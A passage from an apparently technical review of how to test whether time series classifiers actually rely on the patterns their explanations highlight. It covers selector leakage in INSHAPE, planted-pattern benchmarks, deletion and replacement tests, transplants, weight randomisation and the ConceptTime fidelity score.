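INSHAPE's classifier receives zeros in place of the segments the selector removed, so training can turn the choice of which segments to remove into a signal about the class. Lee and colleagues overlook this when they say that classification depends exclusively on the selected segments.

The problem is well known outside time series. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together. One of them, L2X, recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy when its selector passed only one pixel to the predictor. A single pixel's value reveals almost nothing about the digit, but its position can encode the class. The selector identifies the digit from the whole image and picks a pixel to represent it, and the predictor learns which positions correspond to which digits.

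Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective rewards this. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never selects more than one. Their analysis covers INVASE, which randomly keeps or drops each feature and penalises the number kept. Lee and colleagues cite INVASE as a source for their selection mechanism, and their objective has the same form.

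INSHAPE's design blocks the pixel trick. Its selector examines segments one at a time, so the contents of the third segment can't affect whether it keeps the first. But it can still signal the class by dropping a segment. Suppose series of class A look like (1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4) and those of class B like (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5). A selector that keeps only segments at level 4 turns class A series into (0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4) and class B series into six zeros. The classifier is always right, and the penalty is half what it would be if the selector also kept the fives. The explanation for class B is blank, although the fives determined the label.

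Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, analyse this kind of leak in tabular data and prove that the usual training objective can favour leaving out features that matter. For example, if ice cream sells only on days of at least 25 °C, the selector can replace the temperature with zero on every warm day, and the predictor learns that zero means sales. Temperature then appears unimportant on the days when it caused the sales.

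In one INSHAPE experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the classifier with another network, ModernTCN. On ItalyPowerDemand, which has two classes, this version kept an average of 0.7078 segments per series and classified 94.06% of the series correctly. That is 155 segments and 206 correct answers across 219 test series. At least 64 series therefore had no segments, so the classifier received only zeros for them. Since the model made only 13 errors, it classified at least 51 of those 64 correctly.

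A blank input can only be that informative if the selector blanks mostly series from one class. For these series, the selector determined the predicted class, and the explanation was empty. With its usual classifier, INSHAPE selected an average of 1.14 segments on this dataset, which doesn't show whether the same thing happened.

Lee and colleagues neither test for this leak nor cite the work on it. They report that INSHAPE still averaged 81% on 18 UCR datasets, down from about 87%, when they replaced each selected segment with the closest of a set of typical patterns. They take this to confirm that the typical patterns preserve the information that separates the classes. But they put the replacements exactly where the original segments had been and left everything else at zero, so a classifier that relied on which segments were missing would also have passed this test.

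The selected segments in ECG5000 also lay in or near the QRS complex, the main spike of the heartbeat. This location makes medical sense, but it doesn't show what information the blanked segments revealed.

Jethani and colleagues propose a direct check, EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on inputs with features removed at random, so that the gaps carry no information about the class, and then tests it on the features the selector chose. For INSHAPE, this would mean training a new classifier on series with random segments set to zero. If its accuracy on INSHAPE's selections were much lower than INSHAPE's own, the pattern of missing segments had probably revealed the class. Retraining a classifier on the selected segments wouldn't work, because it could also learn to infer the class from that pattern.

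Ellinson and colleagues prevent the leak during training by replacing removed values with random draws from the data instead of zeros, so that the replacements look like ordinary values. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated features. In a time series, a classifier could learn to spot the jumps where a random segment meets its neighbours, so the replacement would have to fit the values on either side.

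## Tests of whether the model relies on the pattern shown

Testing whether a prediction depends on a pattern requires changing the pattern or the model and seeing what happens to the prediction. Several methods do this, and each can give a wrong answer. The systematic review *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) counted 52 measures of explanation quality in six software packages. Of these, 27 alter the input and 15 compare the explanation with a known answer. Only two are specific to time series.

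### Patterns planted at a known position

One test uses synthetic data in which the correct explanation is known. A researcher generates noise, adds a pattern at a recorded position, and makes that pattern the only difference between the classes. If a network then classifies well and its explanation marks the time steps where the pattern was added, this is decent evidence that the network relies on the pattern, because nothing else in the data could have separated the classes.

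The usual score is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of marked steps that lie in the known region, and recall is the share of the region that the explanation marks. A perfect explanation scores 1, and random marking scores about the fraction of the series that the region covers.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues built eight datasets this way. Each series has 150 steps of noise with a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend added somewhere. The two classes differ in the pattern's height (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 steps). The explanations scored poorly on level shifts, probably because they marked the moment of the shift and not the whole raised stretch. But the network may use only that moment, in which case the explanation is right and the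 answer key marks too many steps. The length tasks have a similar problem, because any 30 steps of the long sine wave could have come from the short one.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) also notes that the correct region may depend on the model. In its tests, this inaccuracy did not seem to change the ranking of the methods, so planted patterns may still be good enough for comparing them.

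*ShapeX* points out that earlier benchmarks planted patterns much taller than their surroundings, so a method can score well just by marking outliers. Its own synthetic data include patterns of ordinary height. On one task, the earlier explanation method TimeX++ had an AUPRC of 0.639 with tall patterns but only 0.368 with ordinary ones.

Many explanations do badly even when the correct answer is known. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), no method closely matched the known regions in time series. A good result also applies only to the network tested, and a network trained on real ECGs may behave differently from one trained on sine waves.

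### What ShapeX's scores measure

ShapeX, the 2025 method that explains a separate classifier, slides its learned shapelets along a series and marks the stretches where each responds most strongly. It then replaces different combinations of these stretches with straight lines and calculates each stretch's Shapley value, which is the average change in the classifier's output when that stretch is put back.

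The table gives AUPRC on an ECG dataset for three classifiers. The known regions are QRS complexes, the main spikes of the heartbeats.

| Explanation | Transformer | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeX | 0.723 | 0.720 | 0.721 |
| TimeX++ | 0.660 | 0.673 | 0.651 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.418 | 0.495 | 0.504 |

*ShapeX* presents the nearly equal scores in its row as a sign of robustness. The scores could be close because all three classifiers rely on the QRS complex, or because the explanation depends mostly on the data and very little on the classifier.

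An ablation supports the second reading. When the researchers used the shapelets' responses directly as the explanation, AUPRC was still 0.698. As described, this version never consults the classifier, so it can't show what the classifier relies on. Most of ShapeX's score on this dataset therefore seems to come from shapelets that are good at finding QRS complexes. (Coverage of the known regions did suffer, with the area under the recall curve falling from 0.696 to 0.385.)

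The ground truth used to score the explanations is also doubtful. The task is to detect atrial fibrillation, so a classifier could correctly rely on a missing P wave, but an explanation showing this would receive a lower score.

The researchers also replaced ShapeX's shapelets with those of ShapeFormer, an earlier shapelet classifier, and kept the rest of the procedure. AUPRC fell to 0.472 on the ECGs, and from 0.641 to 0.183 on synthetic data where the number of planted patterns determined the class. ShapeFormer's shapelets are therefore much worse at isolating the annotated regions in this procedure. Because ShapeFormer was not the classifier being explained, the result doesn't show whether ShapeFormer uses its own shapelets. Testing that would require altering the shapelets or their matches inside ShapeFormer and recording its predictions.

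These doubts matter beyond one method, since newer work such as *CoLaX* uses ShapeX as a baseline and also scores explanations against known regions.

### Deleting the matched stretch

Deletion tests whether the model needs the pattern. A program replaces the matched stretch with something else, runs the model again and records the change in the class scores. If the change is much larger than for random stretches of the same length, the model probably relies on the match. (Changing everything outside the mark, as described earlier, tests what the match depends on and not what the prediction depends on.)

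Recording the gap between the top two class scores is better than recording the probability. If deleting the pattern cuts this gap from 10 to 7 in a two-class model, the model has lost a lot of evidence, but the probability only falls from 99.995% to 99.9%.

A deletion test can miss the model's reliance on a pattern that occurs more than once in a series. The series (0, 1, 3, 1, 3, 0) contains the shapelet (1, 3) twice. Flattening the first copy leaves the minimum distance at 0, so the prediction stays the same even if the model uses only this shapelet. ECG patterns repeat in every beat, so the test should delete every close match.

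A deletion test also compares only the parts that someone thought to delete, so it can miss the input the model relies on most. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, explained a network that detects thickened heart muscle from an ECG and the patient's age and sex. When they compared only parts of the ECG, the region a cardiologist would expect ranked first for 57.5% of 40 recordings. When they added age and sex to the comparison, that share fell to 32.5%, and age ranked first for 62.5%.

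### The replacement problem

A more basic difficulty with deletion is that a classifier needs a number at every time step, so any stretch that is removed must be replaced with something. A stretch of zeros is itself an unusual signal and may change the output. In an ECG, flattening a heartbeat's main spike produces something like a pause in the rhythm, which can be a sign of disease.

Suppose a display marks steps 2 to 4 of the series (5, 5, 7, 5, 5) as the important pattern. A "dropout" classifier predicts class A unless some value is below 2, a rule it learned from recordings in which the sensor cut out. A "peak" classifier predicts class A if the value at step 3 is above 4.

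| Filling for steps 2 to 4 | Edited series | Dropout classifier | Peak classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5, 7, 5, 5 | A | A |
| Zeros | 5, 0, 0, 0, 5 | B | B |
| Straight line | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | A | A |

Replacing the bump with zeros changes the output of both classifiers, which suggests that the bump matters, but replacing it with a straight line changes neither output, which suggests that it doesn't. The straight-line test is right about the dropout classifier, which ignores the bump and reacts to the artificial dropout that the zeros create. The zeros test is right about the peak classifier, which looks only at step 3, where the straight line is still high enough to keep the output the same. Because the two classifiers produce identical test results, the results can't show which conclusion is correct for either one.

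Every common filling has a weakness.

| Filling | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Zeros or the mean | Creates a flat stretch, often with a jump at each end |
| Straight line between the ends | Can preserve the level or slope that the model uses |
| Random noise | Can look like a sensor fault |
| Stretch from another recording | Brings in that recording's own class evidence |
| Curve from a generative model | May be unrealistic, or may recreate the deleted pattern |

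The choice of filling sometimes makes little difference. In ShapeX, filling with zeros instead of straight lines lowered AUPRC from 0.723 to 0.709 on the ECGs and from 0.641 to 0.593 on the synthetic data above. But these scores measure overlap with known regions, so they show that the marks stayed in similar places but don't show whether either filling measured reliance correctly.

Baer and colleagues found a case where explanations appeared good or bad depending only on which values replaced the original ones. They replaced time steps one by one, first from most to least important according to an explanation, then in the opposite order. Their score is the average difference in the class probability between the two orders, and it is positive if replacing the most important steps first lowers the probability more. For one class of pulses, with a network called InceptionTime, three explanation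 methods scored between 0.12 and 0.25 when the replacement values were zeros, and between −0.19 and −0.10 when they were random noise. This network was the least accurate in the study (72%).

Baer and colleagues found that deletion scores and known-region scores disagreed across their eight datasets. Explanations for class 1 matched the planted region better on seven datasets, while the deletion test favoured class 0 on six. The average correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, and they conclude that the two approaches measure different things. One possible reason for the difference between classes is that a two-class network must label even a series with no pattern in it, and deleting evidence can do little to lower its confidence in the class it gives such a series. It therefore makes sense to report deletion results separately for each class.

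Menadjiev and colleagues tried to solve the replacement problem with GRAIL, a method that replaces a region with a randomly generated curve. The curve fits the values at the region's edges and has a realistic texture. They scored GRAIL and other explanation methods twice, once with these replacements and once with simpler, less realistic ones. The score is the rank correlation between the importance a method assigns to each part and the change in the model's output when that part is replaced.

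| Dataset | GRAIL, realistic | KernelSHAP, realistic | GRAIL, simple | KernelSHAP, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.87 | −0.23 | −0.18 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic with covariates | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ECG | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| ECG with age and sex | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Wafer (chip manufacturing) | 0.54 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.15 |

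GRAIL scores best on all six datasets when the test replaces the removed evidence with realistic data, while KernelSHAP scores best on all six with simple replacements. An explanation tends to score well when the test removes evidence in the same way as the explanation method did, which Menadjiev and colleagues compare to teaching to the test. They say GRAIL also performs well on real data with the simpler replacements, which is a fair claim for the ECGs but not for FordA or Wafer. The tests used only 20 to 100 series per dataset.

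Realistic replacements seem preferable in principle because they test the model on inputs it might encounter. But the generator that produces them also needs checking. Menadjiev and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates from GRAIL's generator were wrong, especially on the datasets where GRAIL's explanations scored best. Until people can trust a single replacement method, a claim that the model relies on a pattern should hold under at least two quite different ones.

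### Keeping only the matched stretch

The opposite of deleting the matched stretch is to keep it and replace the rest of the series. If the model still gives the same prediction, the stretch may be sufficient for it. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) separates sufficiency from necessity, the property that deletion tests, and tries to remove parts of an explanation that are predictive but unnecessary. If a series contains two copies of a pattern, either copy may be sufficient, although neither is necessary. If the class depends on which of two peaks comes first, both peaks are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

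The replacement problem is worse here because the program replaces most of the series. Keeping only a 20-step match in a 144-step recording means replacing 86% of the input with made-up values. These values may also favour a class by themselves, as they can with the toy classifier from the start of the report, whose score is $4-2x_5-0.1d$.

| Input | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) | 4 | A |
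| Only the match kept, (0, 1, 3, 0, 0) | 4 | A |
| Everything replaced, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 | A |

The matched stretch passes the retention test perfectly, but a blank series also passes. Anyone running this test should therefore also record the model's predictions for a completely replaced series and for series that keep only a different stretch of the same length.

ShapeX includes a gradual version of the test, which replaces the time steps that an explanation ranks lowest and measures how slowly the classifier's performance falls. Across 112 UCR datasets, ShapeX had the best average result at every level of replacement. This is better evidence about the classifiers than the ECG scores, because it uses the classifiers' outputs. But ShapeX learns its shapelets from the true class labels, so it may keep stretches that would help any competent classifier, even if the classifier being explained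 does not use them.

Training the classifier on partly blank series makes blanks less unusual to it. Lee and colleagues did this in INSHAPE, where the retention test is part of every prediction. However, the pattern of blanks can itself reveal the class.

### Transplanting the match

A transplant copies the matched stretch from a donor series of one class into a series of another. If this moves the model's prediction towards the donor's class for many pairs of series, it is strong evidence that the stretch carries information the model uses. Unlike deletion, a transplant tests for a change in a specific direction.

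The toy classifier fails this test. It gives the series (0, 0, 0, 1, 4) a score of −4.05, which puts it in class B. Copying (1, 3) into steps 2 and 3 gives (0, 1, 3, 1, 4) and raises the score only to −4. Copying the donor's last value, 0, instead gives a score of 3.75 and changes the class to A.

Pasting a high stretch into a low series creates a jump at each end, and these jumps may affect the model's output. A good control is to paste in a stretch from another series of the recipient's own class, which also creates joins but should not add evidence for the donor's class. The effect of the pattern is the difference between the two changes in the model's output. Position also matters, because a heartbeat pasted between two others changes the rhythm. If the model measures spacing, its output may change even if it does not use the shape of the beat.

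A failed transplant is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the recipient still contains evidence for its own class, which may outweigh a pattern that the model does use. Deleting the recipient's best match at the same time helps, as does trying the transplant in both directions.

GRAIL can do something similar by replacing a region with data from recordings of a chosen class. If the recordings come from a competing class, the result explains why the model chose one class over the other. Changing the source of the replacements barely affected GRAIL's faithfulness scores, so Menadjiev and colleagues treat it as a way to choose which question the explanation answers, not as a way to improve the explanation.

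### Switching off a shapelet's score

A model that classifies from match scores allows a cleaner test, because a program can change a score without editing the series. Wen and colleagues did this with SBM, the shapelet part of InterpGN, on 30 UEA datasets. For each series, they set one shapelet's match score to 0, recorded how much the probability of the class fell, restored the score and moved on to the next shapelet. The faithfulness of the explanation is the correlation between these changes and the shapelets' weights for that class:

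$$\text{faithfulness}(x)=\rho(w_c,\Delta),\qquad \Delta_k=\hat r_c-\hat r_c^{(k)},$$

where $\hat r_c^{(k)}$ is the probability with shapelet $k$ switched off. On most datasets, the correlation was above 0.5, including some where SBM was not very accurate.

This largely avoids the replacement problem, since an absent shapelet has a score near 0. But SBM multiplies each weight by a match score and adds the results, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. Suppose three shapelets have weights of 3, 2 and 1 for class A and 0 for class B. If all three match scores are 0.5, the correlation is 0.99. If the scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, it is −0.87, because the shapelet with the largest weight is nearly absent from the series. In both cases, the model uses its shapelets exactly as its formula specifies.

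A correlation above 0.5 therefore means that the weights are a reasonable guide to which shapelets matter in a given series. This is useful because the model's general rules for each class show these weights. For a single prediction, though, Wen and colleagues rank shapelets by weight times match score, so comparing the changes with those products would test the ranking more directly.

The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes. With hundreds of shapelets, it can be close to 1 even if switching off any one of them changes the probability by only a thousandth of a percentage point. This is consistent with the earlier finding that SBM's top shapelet alone gives poor accuracy. The test also leaves out InterpGN's deep network, so it doesn't show how much the combined prediction relies on shapelets.

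### Randomising the weights

Another test replaces some or all of the trained weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again for the same series. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on the trained values of those weights. If it does change, it has met only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can be sensitive to the weights and still be wrong.

For shapelet models, the result depends partly on which weights the test randomises. In the toy classifier, changing the shapelet's weight from 0.1 to 7 or 0 would still leave the shapelet displayed over steps 2 and 3, because its position depends only on distance. The same is true of any display that marks the closest match, so the usual overlay necessarily fails this test when only the final layer is randomised.

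Randomising the encoder of a latent prototype network would change where its prototypes match. But projection would still replace each prototype with a real stretch of data, so the plots could look as convincing as before. Song and colleagues' random ECG prototypes, described earlier, are a similar case. The test therefore has to compare the positions and rankings of the matches before and after randomisation, rather than how realistic the matches look.

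The explanations of a trained network and a random one can also look alike because of the signal. Almost any filter responds strongly to the main spike of a heartbeat, so both explanations may mark it. Comparing how they rank all stretches of the signal is more informative than comparing only the top-ranked stretch.

This test would be especially useful for ShapeX, whose shapelets are learned separately from the classifier. If ShapeX still found QRS complexes when explaining a classifier with random weights, its ECG score would not measure reliance. Some methods, including a version of GRAIL, train a fast explainer for one particular network, so testing them also requires retraining the explainer.

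### Why a high fidelity score is not reliance

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptTime, a model with a built-in "fidelity" score. The score measures how well the learned patterns describe an input, although its name suggests that it measures how much the model relies on them.

ConceptTime first trains a forecaster to predict each measurement from the earlier ones. It cuts the series at points where the forecaster is most surprised, then summarises each segment by what the forecaster expected and how it was wrong. Clustering these summaries gives up to 32 prototypes, called concepts. For a new series, the model computes each segment's distance to every concept and converts the distances into shares that add up to 1. A small classifier receives only the shares. For $K$ segments,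 the fidelity score is

$$F(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{K\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{K}d_j\Big),$$

where $d_j$ is the distance from segment $j$ to its nearest concept and $\tau$ is the median distance in the training data.

Suppose there is one segment and two concepts, and $\tau=2$ in both calculations.

| Distances to the two concepts | Shares | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 73% and 27% | 0.61 |
| 11 and 13 | 73% and 27% | 0.004 |

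The shares depend only on the difference between the distances, so the classifier gives the same answer with the same confidence in both rows. Fidelity shows that neither concept describes the second segment well, but it can't show how much the prediction depends on a concept, because the classifier never receives the information that distinguishes the two rows. Fidelity could also be 1, with every segment matching a concept perfectly, even if the classifier did not use most of those concepts.

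Fidelity helps detect unusual inputs. On phone-sensor recordings of human activities, it separated clean recordings from those with added noise with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the amount of noise, while the classifier's confidence performed close to chance. For real changes in a machine's operating conditions, fidelity's average AUROC was only 0.67. On a seizure dataset, it was worse than ordinary confidence at identifying the model's mistakes. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that a model can still misclassify a familiar pattern, and that a high fidelity score could falsely reassure people.

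They tested reliance separately by deleting segments from the seizure data, starting with those closest to a concept, and averaging the accuracy as more were removed. A lower average means that the removed segments mattered more. They first replaced the shares with zeros, which never occur in normal use, and then repeated the test with equal shares for all concepts. The averages were 0.751 when they ranked segments by fidelity, 0.763 with a gradient-based method and 0.788 in random order. Well-described segments therefore mattered slightly more to this classifier, though the evidence for this is the deletion test, not the fidelity score.

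### Whether people understand the model better

An explanation could pass all of these tests and still be useless to its readers. A controlled study would give one group of people the model's predictions with matched patterns and another group the predictions alone. Both groups would then predict how the model responds to new or edited recordings, or decide when to overrule it. If the patterns show people what the model relies on, the first group should do better.

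None of the user studies described earlier made this comparison. Ghods and Cook's participants could see the predicted label on the display, and the clinicians and medical students only rated ECG prototypes. Xie and colleagues' volunteers edited a model, but the study had no control condition.

Baer and colleagues note that user studies take so much time and money that researchers developing explanation methods usually rely on computed scores. Menadjiev and colleagues call usefulness to experts the most important question they want to address, and plan a user study next.
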